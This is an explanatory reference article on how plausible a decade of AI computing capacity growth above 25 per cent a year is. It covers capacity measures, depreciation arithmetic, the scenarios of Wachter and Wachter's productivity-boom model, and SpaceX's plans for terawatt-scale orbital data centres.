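# A decade of AI capacity growth above 25 per cent a year: how plausible it is and what scenarios for the 2030s assume

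## What AI capacity is and how fast 25 per cent a year compounds

AI capacity is the stock of AI computing equipment installed in the world's data centres at a given date. Whether it could grow by more than 25 per cent a year for ten years bears on whether and when AI brings a large rise in economic output. The 25 per cent figure comes from a remark in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, in which Wachter and Wachter (2026) infer from companies' spending how much growth AI may bring. They calculate that capacity would have to grow by more than 25 per cent a year to reach four terawatts (4,000 gigawatts) within a decade, and none of their scenarios for the years after 2030 produces such a rate. The research group Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips the main manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts.

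The equipment consists of specialised chips and the servers, networks, cooling plant and buildings that support them. Developers use the chips first to train AI models, by adjusting them on large amounts of data, and then for inference, which is running the finished models for users. Five American companies (Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle) do most of the building. Their combined capital expenditure, or spending on long-lived equipment and buildings, rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025, by Wachter and Wachter's count, which includes warehouses and offices as well as data centres.

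### Four measures of the same equipment

Growth rates for AI capacity differ widely from one publication to the next, and much of the difference comes from the unit.

Builders and electricity companies measure capacity in gigawatts, the power that the equipment could draw if all of it ran at full load. The figure depends on which equipment is counted. Each chip has a rated maximum power, and the servers around it need more. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranks sites by "IT power", the total that the computing hardware requires. To include cooling and get the power of the whole facility, Epoch AI usually multiplies IT power by about 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else. For the 30-gigawatt world figure, it instead added up the chips' rated power and multiplied by 2.5 to cover everything else on the site. The notes to its chip sales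 database, *AI Chip Sales*, give that ratio as roughly two, which would bring the world total down to about 24 gigawatts. Both totals are maximums, because chips do not run at full load all the time and some of those sold by the end of 2025 were still waiting for installation.

Computing capacity, the number of operations per second that the stock can perform, comes closer to what AI developers want. Epoch AI counts it in H100-equivalents, after the Nvidia H100, the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Another chip's value in H100-equivalents is its peak number of 8-bit operations per second divided by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many as the H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. This measure relies on chips' specifications, but real performance also depends on memory and on the links between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists an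 estimate that takes both into account, in which the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for plain computing capacity.

Effective compute also counts improvements in software. It is computing power multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. Algorithmic efficiency rises when developers need less computing to reach a fixed level of performance. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, put the gain in training at roughly threefold a year. At that rate, a data centre's effective compute for training would triple in a year with no change in hardware.

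Economists tend to count dollars of equipment, because that is what company accounts record. Wachter and Wachter build their model in dollars and convert the results at $12.5 billion per gigawatt. They acknowledge that another estimate runs as high as $40 billion, at which the same spending would buy less than a third as many gigawatts. Epoch AI has put the data centre that Amazon runs for the AI developer Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, at about 1.1 gigawatts, $35 billion and 700,000 H100-equivalents. That is some $32 billion per gigawatt, towards the top of the range.

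### One data centre, four growth rates

A hypothetical data centre has chips with a combined rated power of 70 megawatts. At first they are all A100s, the Nvidia chip that came before the H100. Within a year the owner replaces them all with H100s, leaving the power supply unchanged. According to Epoch AI's chip data, an A100 is rated at 400 watts, cost about $12,000 and counts as 0.32 of an H100, while an H100 is rated at 700 watts and cost about $25,000.

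| Measure | Before | After | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated power of the chips | 70 MW | 70 MW | 0% |
| Purchase price of the chips | $2.1 billion | $2.5 billion | 19% |
| Computing capacity (H100-equivalents) | 55,000 | 100,000 | 81% |
| Effective compute (H100-equivalents, base-year algorithms) | 55,000 | 300,000 | about 440% |

The last row assumes the threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency. The number of chips falls from 175,000 to 100,000.

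Whole fleets behave in the same way. OpenAI disclosed that the data centres it rents had 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, which is about threefold growth a year. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the same fleet comes to roughly 100,000, then 400,000, then 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or about fourfold a year. The unit can also reverse a ranking. In November 2026 New Carlisle was the largest AI data centre that Epoch AI tracked by power, with 1,037 megawatts of IT power against 946 for Colossus 2 in Memphis. Yet Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* has Colossus 2 as the largest by computing capacity, at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. (The order by power is shaky. Epoch AI expects an estimate of this kind to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth only about 80 per cent of the time.)

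Growth of 25 per cent a year is much harder to achieve in gigawatts than in operations per second, because chips improve. OpenAI's figures imply that its computing capacity per gigawatt rose by about a third a year. If the world's stock improved at that pace for ten years and also grew by 25 per cent a year in gigawatts, its computing capacity would grow by about 67 per cent a year, or some 170-fold over the decade. If the 25 per cent referred to operations per second instead, the world could reach it even if the stock shrank a little in gigawatts every year. Two years of one company's data are weak evidence for a ten-year trend, but any steady improvement in chips would make computing capacity grow faster than power. The four-terawatt target is a quantity of power, so the threshold that goes with it is a growth rate in gigawatts.

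### Stock, gross additions and depreciation

AI equipment wears out, and newer equipment makes it obsolete. The stock therefore follows a simple identity, which Wachter and Wachter use for dollars of equipment and which works equally well for gigawatts:

next year's stock = this year's stock × (1 − depreciation rate) + gross additions

Gross additions are everything that companies install in the year, including replacements. The depreciation rate is the share of the stock that wears out or becomes obsolete in a year. Wachter and Wachter set it at 25 per cent for AI equipment, which corresponds to a useful life of four years.

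If the industry starts the year with 100 gigawatts of capacity and loses a quarter of it, 75 remain, so it has to install 50 to finish at 125. Half of the new capacity replaces what was lost. In general, the gross additions needed, as a share of the starting stock, equal the growth rate plus the depreciation rate.

If the industry keeps installing 50 gigawatts a year, the stock grows from 125 gigawatts to 144 and then 158 over the next two years, and its growth rate falls from 25 per cent to 15 and then 10. The stock never passes 200 gigawatts, because at that size a year's losses are also 50 gigawatts. With any constant yearly addition, however large, the stock eventually levels off. To keep the stock growing at 25 per cent a year, the industry has to raise its gross additions by 25 per cent a year as well, from 50 gigawatts in the first year to about 370 in the tenth.

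The right depreciation rate is debatable. Microsoft and Alphabet both lengthened the useful life they assume for servers from four years to six. Amazon had also gone to six, but in 2025 it cut some of its equipment back to five, citing the pace of development in AI. Wachter and Wachter also try a rate of 15 per cent, based on a third of the cost being buildings and power supply, which lose 5 per cent a year, and the rest being computing equipment, which loses 20 per cent. At that rate, the industry in the example above would need to install 40 gigawatts instead of 50.

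The depreciation rate also affects estimates of how much equipment exists. If a stock is steady, its size equals gross additions divided by the depreciation rate. Wachter and Wachter use the $155 billion spent in 2022 to infer a stock of $620 billion at 25 per cent depreciation and about $1,030 billion at 15 per cent.

Measuring capacity in gigawatts adds a complication, because new chips can use the buildings and grid connections of the obsolete chips they replace. All 50 gigawatts of gross additions in the example require new chips, but much of that capacity can go into sites that already have electricity.

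Published totals often leave out retirements. Epoch AI does not deduct retired chips from its count, so its total is cumulative sales. The group reasons that sales have grown so fast that old chips make up little of the stock. That is reasonable while computing capacity multiplies every year, but it would not be at slower growth rates. If the working stock grew by 25 per cent a year for ten years, with 25 per cent annual depreciation, it would reach 9.3 times its original size, while the cumulative total would reach 17.6 times the original stock.

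### Ten years of compounding

A stock that grows at a constant yearly rate g is (1 + g)¹⁰ times its original size after ten years. At 25 per cent it doubles about every 3.1 years. The table compares that rate with four others and shows the gross additions each requires if depreciation is 25 per cent.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Multiple after ten years | Gross additions per year, as a share of the stock |
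|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 10.2 years | 2.0 | 32% |
| 15% | 5.0 years | 4.0 | 40% |
| 25% | 3.1 years | 9.3 | 50% |
| 40% | 2.1 years | 28.9 | 65% |
| 100% | 1 year | 1,024 | 125% |

Several of these rates are close to published figures. Seven per cent is close to the 6.8 per cent that Wachter and Wachter expect in the long run. The International Energy Agency, in *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, expects the electricity consumption of data centres to double by 2030 and that of AI-focused data centres to triple. Counted from 2025, doubling means growth of about 15 per cent a year and tripling almost exactly 25. Electricity consumption is not the same as installed capacity, and the agency's forecast covers five years, not ten. Still, the threshold rate is within the range that a cautious official body expects for the near term. The 100 per cent rate matches Epoch AI's finding that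 the power needs of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every year between 2019 and 2025, but that finding covers the largest single systems, not the world's stock.

Small changes in the rate make a large difference over a decade. At 20 per cent a year the stock grows 6.2-fold, and at 30 per cent 13.8-fold. The order of fast and slow years does not affect the final stock, so fast early growth lowers the rate needed later. If capacity doubled in each of the first two years, it would need to grow only 11 per cent a year over the remaining eight to match the 9.3-fold growth that 25 per cent a year produces. A single year without growth would raise the required rate for the other nine to 28 per cent.

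The starting point matters just as much. Thirty gigawatts growing at 25 per cent a year for ten years becomes about 280 gigawatts, far less than four terawatts. Wachter and Wachter's decade of growth begins after 2030, when capacity in their model is already much larger.

### Twenty-five per cent and 25-fold

Growth of 25 per cent a year is easy to confuse with MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimate that AI research effort is growing at least 25-fold a year. By AI research effort they mean the useful research thinking that all running AI systems do together, expressed as the number of human researchers it would take to match it. Growth of 25 per cent multiplies a quantity by 1.25 in a year, while 25-fold growth multiplies it by 25, an increase of 2,400 per cent. Over ten years, the first multiplies it by 9.3 and the second by about 10¹⁴, or a hundred trillion, which is the total in MacAskill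 and Moorhouse's aggressive scenario.

Most of that growth comes from larger training runs and better algorithms. The component closest to AI capacity is the computing power available for inference, which they take to be growing about 2.5-fold a year. Even that is an increase of 150 per cent a year, but it is measured in operations per second, so it includes chip improvements that a figure in gigawatts leaves out. A stock growing at 25 per cent a year would take more than fourteen years to grow 25-fold.

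## A model of rare productivity booms and its three scenarios for 2030

A company that spends tens of billions of dollars on data centres presumably expects to earn the money back, which it can do only if AI equipment becomes much more productive than it was when the company spent a fraction of that sum. Wachter and Wachter use the spending to infer the rise in productivity that would justify it, a factor of about 2.7. They then consider what happens if one or two more jumps of that size arrive by 2030, and how fast the AI sector would grow after that. Their statement that no scenario produces growth of 25 per cent a year depends on their assumptions at each step.

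### Two sectors and a jump in productivity

The economy in the model has an AI sector and a sector for everything else. Each turns capital into output by the same formula, which economists call a Cobb–Douglas production function:

output = productivity^(2/3) × capital^(1/3)

Capital here means the dollar value of equipment and buildings, so the AI sector's capital is AI capacity valued at cost. Workers do not appear separately because the productivity term includes their contribution. Output doubles if productivity and capital both double, but rises by only 26 per cent if capital alone doubles, because each extra dollar of capital adds less than the last.

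In the model, productivity outside AI never changes. Productivity in the AI sector is also flat in most years, but every year carries some probability of a rare boom that multiplies it by a fixed factor. The mathematics is adapted from research on rare economic disasters. In those models, a disaster reduces productivity and capital by the same proportion, so companies have no reason to change how much they invest. Here, a boom raises productivity without adding equipment, so companies suddenly have far too little of it.

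To find out how much they need, compare what the last dollar of equipment earns with what it costs. Investors in the AI sector require a return of 15 per cent a year, and the equipment loses 25 per cent of its value, so a dollar of it has to earn 40 cents a year. Under the production function, an extra dollar earns

1/3 × (productivity / capital)^(2/3)

Setting this equal to 0.40 and solving for capital gives

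best capital stock = productivity × (0.333 / 0.40)^(3/2) ≈ 0.76 × productivity

The bracket contains only constants, so the best stock rises in proportion to productivity. Just after a boom that multiplies productivity by 2.7, an extra dollar of equipment earns about 77 cents a year. Companies keep building until the stock is also 2.7 times as large, when the last dollar earns 40 cents again. The required return is the same before and after the boom and cancels out, so an observer can work out the size of the boom from the growth of the stock alone.

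Output rises by 93 per cent in the year of the boom, when companies have only the equipment they ordered earlier. It reaches 2.7 times its pre-boom level once the equipment has caught up.

### Estimating the size of a boom

Wachter and Wachter assume that a boom took place before 2024 and that the spending of 2024 to 2027 is the response to it. The five large companies' capital expenditure over those four years adds up to $2,452 billion, and the stock before the boom was $620 billion. To keep the algebra simple, the model has the whole enlargement happen in the first year. If the boom multiplies productivity by B, the companies then have to pay for

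- the first year's wear on the old stock: 0.25 × 620
- the enlargement of the stock: (B − 1) × 620
- three years' wear on the enlarged stock: 3 × 0.25 × B × 620

Setting the sum equal to 2,452 and solving for B gives

B = (2,452 / 620 + 0.75) / 1.75 ≈ 2.7

About $1,050 billion goes to enlarging the stock from $620 billion to roughly $1,670 billion. The other $1,400 billion replaces worn-out or obsolete equipment.

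About three-quarters of the $2,452 billion was a forecast when Wachter and Wachter wrote, since it falls in 2026 and 2027. No company had given formal guidance for 2027, so they estimated that year's figure from contracts, leases and revenue targets. Other forecasters had similar numbers. In May 2026, wallstreet-online's *Aktien teurer als Anleihen?* reported that Morgan Stanley expected spending of $800 billion in 2026 and $1.1 trillion in 2027. If spending in 2027 only matched the 2026 forecast, the formula would give a boom of 2.4. The depreciation rate matters about as much. At 15 per cent instead of 25, the starting stock is larger and the boom shrinks to 2.2.

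A bigger problem is that the formula puts the whole enlargement in 2024, whereas almost half of the spending comes in 2027. Equipment installed in 2027 has had no time to wear out, so more of it is left at the end. The table adds up the stock year by year, using the same starting figure, spending and depreciation rate.

| Year | Stock at start ($ billion) | Lost to depreciation | Spending | Stock at end |
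|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 620 | 155 | 226 | 691 |
| 2025 | 691 | 173 | 381 | 899 |
| 2026 | 899 | 225 | 755 | 1,429 |
| 2027 | 1,429 | 357 | 1,090 | 2,162 |

The stock ends at $2.16 trillion, 3.5 times its starting value. If companies want that much equipment, the boom that justifies it is 3.5, not 2.7. In slides from May 2026, Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that back-loaded spending would raise the estimate. They give a range of 3.4 to 5.0, where the upper figure ignores depreciation, but kept 2.7 for the scenarios.

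The same table can be used to check the conversion to gigawatts. At $12.5 billion per gigawatt, the $899 billion stock at the end of 2025 corresponds to 72 gigawatts, more than twice Epoch AI's estimate of about 30 worldwide. Some of the gap arises because the dollar figures include warehouses and ordinary cloud servers. But a cost nearer $30 billion per gigawatt, like that of the New Carlisle site, would almost close it. The model therefore probably overstates how many gigawatts its dollar figures represent.

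### What managers believe and what is true

The estimate describes what managers appear to believe about AI, and they may be wrong. Wachter and Wachter's leading example is the fibre-optic boom of the late 1990s, when telecommunications companies laid far more cable than customers then needed. If customers are unwilling to pay for more AI, the investments will lose money, share prices will fall and some builders may go bankrupt. The slides also mention the possibility that the present approach to AI stops improving as developers scale it up.

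Overbuilding can also happen when every company is right about the technology. If only one or two companies can win the market, each contender may build as though it will be among them, and together they build too much. Wachter and Wachter test how far this could distort the result by running the calculation separately for each company, as if it expected to be the sole survivor. The implied booms range from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle, which started from a very small base. The boom is large for every company, so the high total does not come from adding up rivals' plans. But the test cannot show that the plans are compatible, and if some of the companies fail, the installed stock will be smaller than the model assumes.

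Companies might also invest too little. Managers may be cautious, or reluctant to change a business that already works, and a company with market power may hold back capacity to keep prices high. In either case the true boom would be larger than the spending implies. The calculation also leaves out the AI developer xAI and the smaller data-centre companies. Including them raises the slides' figure for spending in 2027 from $1,090 billion to $1,223 billion.

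Wachter and Wachter call the estimate of 2.7 a lower bound on one slide and an upper bound on another. Both labels make sense because they apply to different quantities. If companies expect profits beyond the required return, they must believe in a boom larger than 2.7, so the figure is a lower bound on their beliefs. If they are too optimistic, it is an upper bound on what the technology will deliver. As an estimate of the true productivity gain, it could be too high or too low.

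How much weight to give the model depends on whether large companies usually invest well. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment, Productivity Growth, and the Economics* (2026), Jessica Wachter agreed that the model assumes they do. She defended the assumption by saying that the largest American companies have allocated capital successfully over the past 20 years or so. Her interviewer, Teddy Downey, disagreed completely. He argued that these companies had grown by buying competitors, and that Meta's big spending on new projects such as the metaverse had mostly failed. Neither offered data, though Wachter said that threefold gains in productivity are rare for companies of this size, and that she still needed to collect some of the evidence. She and her co-author write that the boom does not yet show up in productivity figures for the whole economy.

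### Two coin flips

The boom behind the current spending might be the only one. To allow for more, Wachter and Wachter give 2029 and 2030 each a 50 per cent chance of another boom of the same size. They chose 50 per cent because a yes-or-no event is most uncertain at that probability. In the interview, Jessica Wachter called a coin flip the best way to model "nobody knows". The paper also notes that forecasts of advanced AI differ widely. In March 2026 the typical forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was that artificial general intelligence would arrive in about 2028. A survey of 2,778 AI researchers put the chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047 at 50 per cent.

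Two coin flips produce three scenarios.

| Scenario | Further booms | Probability | AI capital stock | Stock at $12.5 billion per gigawatt | AI share of output | GDP added by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | $1.76 trillion | 141 GW | 8% | 5% |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | $4.75 trillion | 380 GW | 19% | 20% |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | $12.77 trillion | 1,020 GW | 39% | 58% |

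(The introduction to the paper puts the added GDP in the singularity scenario at about 40 per cent. The detailed results and the abstract have 58.)

The moderate stock is 2.7 times the original $620 billion, plus a little extra that companies hold in case of later booms. Each further boom multiplies it by 2.7 again. The effect on GDP is much smaller at first because the AI sector starts out small. When companies hold the optimal amount of capital, AI output in the model is 1.2 times the capital stock, so the original stock produced about $740 billion, or 3 per cent of a $24 trillion economy. In the moderate scenario AI output rises to about $2 trillion, which adds $1.3 trillion, or 5 per cent, to the economy. In the singularity scenario AI output is close to $15 trillion, which by the same calculation adds 58 per cent.

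Wachter and Wachter hold the rest of the economy constant in these figures, although ordinary growth would add roughly 19 per cent over the same seven years. They also leave out any benefit to other industries from cheaper or better AI, and Jessica Wachter agreed in the interview that this makes the GDP figures too low. She compared the moderate scenario's yearly effect on growth with that of the information technology boom of the 1990s.

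Even so, the moderate scenario would feel like a bust to the companies. If they spend as forecast, they will own $2.16 trillion of capital at the end of 2027. The scenario has only $1.76 trillion, so their stock would have to shrink by almost a fifth. Maintaining that smaller stock would take $441 billion a year, 60 per cent less than they plan to spend in 2027. Jessica Wachter told The Capitol Forum that people would see this outcome as a disappointment, with a massive slowdown in investment.

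The gap could also mean that 2.7 is too low. With a boom of 3.5, which fits the year-by-year total, the moderate stock would be about $2.3 trillion and no contraction would be needed. The difference compounds with every boom, so the singularity stock would be about $28 trillion, more than double the published figure. Alternatively, companies may already be building for the booms they hope to see in 2029 and 2030, in which case the stock is real but the productivity gain behind it is smaller. Wachter and Wachter rule this out by assuming that nobody anticipates the coin flips before 2028, which they admit is unrealistic.

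From 2028 the companies in the model anticipate productivity booms. They have to order equipment before they know whether a boom will come, and an even chance of one makes it worth holding 78 per cent more equipment than they would otherwise need. The best stock for the start of 2029 is therefore $2,966 billion, much of which is surplus if the booms do not arrive.

Even if a productivity boom arrives, companies cannot install trillions of dollars of equipment at once. Wachter and Wachter assume that from 2029 companies close a third of the gap between their actual and optimal capital stock each year. Starting from $2,966 billion, the singularity scenario would then have about $7.3 trillion of capital at the start of 2031 and $9.2 trillion a year later. The economy would therefore not reach the capital stock in the table, or the full 58 per cent addition to GDP, until the mid-2030s. AI capacity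 in dollars would still grow by about 25 per cent in 2031, but by only 13 per cent in 2032 and less after that.

Assuming a 50 per cent chance of a boom in each of two years is less neutral than it sounds, because it implies a 75 per cent chance of at least one further boom. Someone equally ignorant might instead assume even odds of at least one boom over the two years, which works out at 29 per cent a year. The moderate scenario would then have a probability of 50 per cent, the transformative scenario 41 per cent and the singularity scenario 9 per cent. The data do not favour either assumption. *AI transition calculator* (Wachter and Wachter) provides a spreadsheet in which readers can try their own inputs.

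Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*, a newsletter on the economics of AI, recommends the moderate scenario as the benchmark for decisions and treats the other two as tail risks. This is odd, because the model gives those two a combined probability of 75 per cent. But the reasoning is sound, because the moderate scenario needs only the boom that companies are already spending on, while the other two depend on probabilities that nobody has estimated.

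### Growth after 2030

After the two coin flips, the yearly chance of a boom drops to a permanent 4 per cent. Wachter and Wachter get this figure from the stock market. The standard formula for valuing a share whose dividends grow steadily, known as the Gordon growth model, is

dividend yield = required return − dividend growth

In May 2026 the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, traded at about 94 times their yearly dividends. That is a dividend yield of 1.06 per cent. For the required return, Wachter and Wachter take the 2.7 per cent that 30-year inflation-protected government bonds pay and add 5 per cent for the risk of owning shares, which they round to 8. Dividends must then grow by about 7 per cent a year after inflation. They assign that growth rate to the AI sector. Since a boom adds 169 per cent to productivity, the yearly probability p has to satisfy

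p × 1.69 = 0.07

which gives about 4 per cent. Using the rounded probability, expected growth is 0.04 × 1.69, or 6.8 per cent a year. In the long run the AI sector's productivity, capital and output all grow at this expected rate, and it is the model's forecast for AI capacity after 2030.

This is the weakest step in the calculation, because the dividends come from 500 companies in every kind of business, while the AI sector accounts for 3 per cent of output before the boom and 8 per cent in the moderate scenario. The formula cannot separate AI profits from oil or insurance profits. If investors really expected 7 per cent growth for the market as a whole and most industries grew more slowly, AI would have to grow faster than 7 per cent. If share prices are high for some other reason, the 7 per cent figure is weak evidence about AI.

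A low dividend yield also has other causes. The Corner's *S&P 500’s dividend yield falls to 1.04 per cent* attributes the record low of 2026 to the weight of large technology companies that pay small dividends or none. These companies are keeping the money to invest, which should raise their dividends later. The formula therefore correctly implies some growth, but reinvesting at ordinary returns produces growth even without a productivity boom.

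Many companies also pay their shareholders by buying back shares. Buybacks by companies in the index reached a record $1.02 trillion in the twelve months to September 2025 (S&P Dow Jones Indices, 2025). Buybacks reduce the number of shares, so dividends per share can grow faster than the total cash that companies pay out. Wachter and Wachter say they want to measure the growth of total cash flows, so the yield should include buybacks, less the value of any new shares issued. If net buybacks were as large as dividends, the total yield would be about 2.1 per cent, implied growth would fall to 6 per cent, and the chance of a boom would fall to about 3.5 per cent a year.

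The allowance for risk matters more. If it is 3 per cent instead of 5, implied growth is 4.6 per cent and the yearly chance of a boom is 2.7 per cent. In May 2026, wallstreet-online, citing Reuters, reported that the premium on American shares over bonds had fallen below zero. This could mean that investors are accepting low returns, in which case 5 per cent is too high, or that they expect fast growth that the measure leaves out.

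So far, dividends have grown much more slowly than the inferred rate. According to S&P Dow Jones Indices (2026), payments per share in the index rose from $66.92 in 2022 to $78.92 in 2025. That is 5.7 per cent a year before inflation, while the model requires 7 per cent after inflation. The organisation expected another mid-single-digit rise in 2026. These figures do not support the forecast, though three years is too short a period to refute a claim about the distant future.

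Most of these corrections lower the growth rate, and none brings it near 25 per cent. For growth to be that high, investors would have to require a return of about 26 per cent a year on ordinary shares.

### Whether the model can produce 25 per cent a year

A company's value is the sum of its future earnings, with each year's earnings discounted at the required return. If earnings grow faster than the discount rate for ever, each year adds more to the sum than the year before, and the company is infinitely valuable. Wachter and Wachter rule this out with a condition that amounts to

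p × 1.69 < 0.15

The left side is expected growth, and the right side is the return that investors require in the AI sector, which is 15 per cent a year. Permanent expected growth must therefore stay below 15 per cent, whatever happens to investment or share prices. If investors required only 10 per cent, the limit would be 10 per cent. The model excludes permanent growth of 25 per cent whatever the data, so the absence of such growth from the results is not evidence against it.

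With a ten-year burst, by contrast, the value stays finite as long as growth eventually slows. The model already contains a shorter burst: in the two years with a 50 per cent chance of a boom, expected productivity growth is 85 per cent a year. Expected growth of 25 per cent requires a yearly boom probability of only about 15 per cent. If the probability fell from 50 per cent to 15 per cent after 2030 and stayed there for ten years before dropping to 4 per cent, AI capacity would be expected to grow 9.3-fold over the decade, once companies had installed the equipment they wanted.

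This does not happen in the published scenarios because they close the window after two years. Jessica Wachter told The Capitol Forum that the coin flips could not continue for ever without making the economy explode, and that the forecasts she and her brother had seen mostly run to the early 2030s. These are reasons to end the 50 per cent probability at some point, but they do not show that it should fall to 4 per cent in 2030. The evidence for 4 per cent is the dividend yield.

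Even with a 4 per cent chance each year, luck could deliver a very fast decade. The 6.8 per cent average hides how uneven growth is in the model. In about two out of three decades no boom occurs at all, and capacity does not grow. One boom in ten years is equivalent to growth of 10 per cent a year and two booms to 22 per cent. Three booms multiply productivity about 19-fold, or 35 per cent a year, so a decade above 25 per cent needs at least three. The chance of that is one minus the chances of zero, one and two booms:

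1 − (0.96¹⁰ + 10 × 0.04 × 0.96⁹ + 45 × 0.04² × 0.96⁸)
= 1 − (0.665 + 0.277 + 0.052) ≈ 0.006

The chance is 0.6 per cent, or about one decade in 160 (this reference's calculation from the model's parameters). The model's exact figure would be slightly lower, since a boom in the last year or two of the decade leaves companies little time to build. Raising the yearly probability to the highest value the finiteness condition allows, just under 9 per cent, increases the chance to about 5 per cent.

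The odds are far better for a decade that starts earlier. In the singularity scenario, to which Wachter and Wachter give a probability of 25 per cent, the stock grows from $620 billion at the beginning of 2024 to about $11 trillion at the beginning of 2034, even if companies close only a third of the gap each year. That is growth of about a third a year. In the transformative scenario, growth is about 22 per cent a year, just below the 25 per cent threshold. A decade above 25 per cent is therefore quite likely in their model if it includes the present boom and two more. Reaching the four-terawatt target within ten years of the coin flips would take a further decade of growth, at more than 25 per cent a year from the 380 gigawatts in the transformative scenario but only about 15 per cent a year from the 1,020 gigawatts in the singularity scenario.

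## The four-terawatt calculation behind the 25 per cent figure

The four-terawatt target goes back to Elon Musk, whose rocket company SpaceX acquired the AI developer xAI in February 2026 and plans to put data centres in orbit. That month the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and John Collison questioned him about the plan in *Elon Musk*. Musk expected that in five years launches would carry at least "a few hundred gigawatts per year" of AI capacity into space, with the rate still rising. Each year's launches would then exceed everything installed on Earth up to that point. He thought SpaceX could reach "around a terawatt a year of AI in space" before rocket fuel became hard to supply. To go further, he wanted to launch from the Moon.

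Patel estimated that launching 100 gigawatts in a year would take about 10,000 flights of Starship, SpaceX's new reusable rocket, or roughly one an hour. Musk agreed, and said SpaceX was preparing for that many launches a year and perhaps for 20,000 or 30,000. By Patel's ratio, 30,000 flights would carry about 300 gigawatts. A terawatt a year would take 100,000 flights, or half that if SpaceX doubles Starship's payload as it intends.

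SpaceX is more cautious in its share-offering documents. Fortune (2026) reported on 20 May that the company planned to deploy its first AI satellites as early as 2028. In its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 1 June, SpaceX repeated that date and said that adding 100 gigawatts a year would involve "thousands of launches per year and the transport of approximately one million metric tons". The tonnage assumes satellites that carry 100 kilowatts of computing power per ton. Wachter and Wachter treat the 100 gigawatts as a goal, but SpaceX gave no year for reaching it in that passage.

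The amended filing also includes a terawatt figure, but for hardware production rather than launches. Terafab, a chip-making project with Tesla and Intel, has a "long-term goal of producing one terawatt of compute hardware each year", for which the partners had not yet agreed a timeline or budget. SpaceX expects a base on the Moon to make "terawatt-scale annual AI compute growth" possible, whereas Musk had told Patel that rockets from Earth could manage the first terawatt. Elsewhere in its offering papers, the company warned that the orbital plans "may not achieve commercial viability", as The Next Web's *SpaceX’s IPO filing says its orbital data centres may never work* reported.

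Musk has since repeated the one-terawatt figure. According to Stocktwits' *SpaceX's Extraterrestrial Datacenter Vision*, he estimated in May that Starship could lift about 10 million tons a year, enough for a terawatt of AI satellites. On an earnings call in August, SpaceX (2026) brought the first launches forward to 2027. Musk told analysts that he hoped Starship would carry more than a million tons a year into orbit, and eventually probably 10 million, but he gave no year for either figure. At 100 kilowatts per ton, that would be 100 gigawatts and one terawatt a year, respectively. SpaceX's existing rockets carry about 2,500 tons a year.

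SpaceX's nearer-term targets are mostly for data centres on the ground, and they have risen too. In August it had 1.4 gigawatts and expected more than 2 by the end of 2026. By the end of September it had 1.7, according to Fakti's *SpaceX beats expectations with $14.6 billion in revenue* (2026). Hargreaves Lansdown's *SpaceX (Q3 Results)* (2026) gives the latest plan as about 3 gigawatts by the end of 2026 and another 10 in 2027, which is one hundredth of a terawatt a year.

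### From yearly launches to an installed stock

Musk's terawatt is the capacity of new equipment added each year, while the Wachters' model measures the total stock. To compare the two, Wachter and Wachter calculate the stock that one terawatt a year could maintain. A steady stock equals annual gross additions divided by the depreciation rate, so at 25 per cent depreciation it would be 1,000 / 0.25 = 4,000 gigawatts, or four terawatts. (Musk told Patel that the whole United States uses about half a terawatt of electricity on average.) Additions of 250 gigawatts a year, a low reading of "a few hundred", would maintain one terawatt. This is why Wachter and Wachter consider Musk's five-year forecast to be of the same order as their singularity scenario.

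The result depends heavily on the depreciation rate. At 15 per cent, the lower rate they also try, a terawatt a year would maintain 6.7 terawatts. Patel suggested that equipment in orbit would lose its value faster because it is hard to repair. If a third of it failed or became obsolete each year, the stock would settle at three terawatts. Starting from 380 gigawatts, capacity would have to grow by 33 per cent a year to reach 6.7 terawatts in ten years, or by 23 per cent a year to reach three terawatts.

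The 25 per cent depreciation rate describes how quickly equipment loses economic value, partly because better chips come out. But an outdated satellite still counts at its full power until it fails or its owner switches it off. If every satellite ran at full power for exactly four years and then stopped, adding a terawatt a year would build up four terawatts in four years. If a quarter of the stock disappeared each year instead, the total would approach four terawatts but never reach it.

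### The growth rate each scenario needs

Wachter and Wachter write that reaching four terawatts within a decade would take growth above 25 per cent a year, without saying which of their scenarios they start from. The required rate is

(4,000 / starting stock in gigawatts)^(1/10) − 1

Each starting stock is the model's dollar value for the end of 2030 divided by the cost of a gigawatt. The table shows the results at the Wachters' cost of $12.5 billion and at $40 billion, the highest cost they cite. The growth rates and the $40 billion conversions are this reference's calculations.

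| Scenario | Stock at $12.5 billion per GW | Growth needed per year | Stock at $40 billion per GW | Growth needed per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 141 GW | 40% | 44 GW | 57% |
| Transformative | 380 GW | 26.5% | 119 GW | 42% |
| Singularity | 1,020 GW | 15% | 319 GW | 29% |

The 25 per cent threshold therefore applies to the transformative scenario. The moderate scenario needs faster growth, while the singularity scenario needs much less, because capacity would only have to quadruple, which takes about 15 per cent a year. Even that is more than twice the 6.8 per cent that the model predicts after 2030. The Wachters' conclusion that none of the scenarios reaches the required growth on its expected path so holds for all three, although the shortfall varies a great deal.

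The required growth rate also varies with the cost of a gigawatt. Hargreaves Lansdown puts SpaceX's cost at $30 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt, and at $40 billion even the singularity scenario needs growth of 29 per cent. Wachter and Wachter say their comparison avoids taking a stand on the cost per gigawatt. A constant cost would not affect their 6.8 per cent growth rate, but their starting stocks depend directly on the cost.

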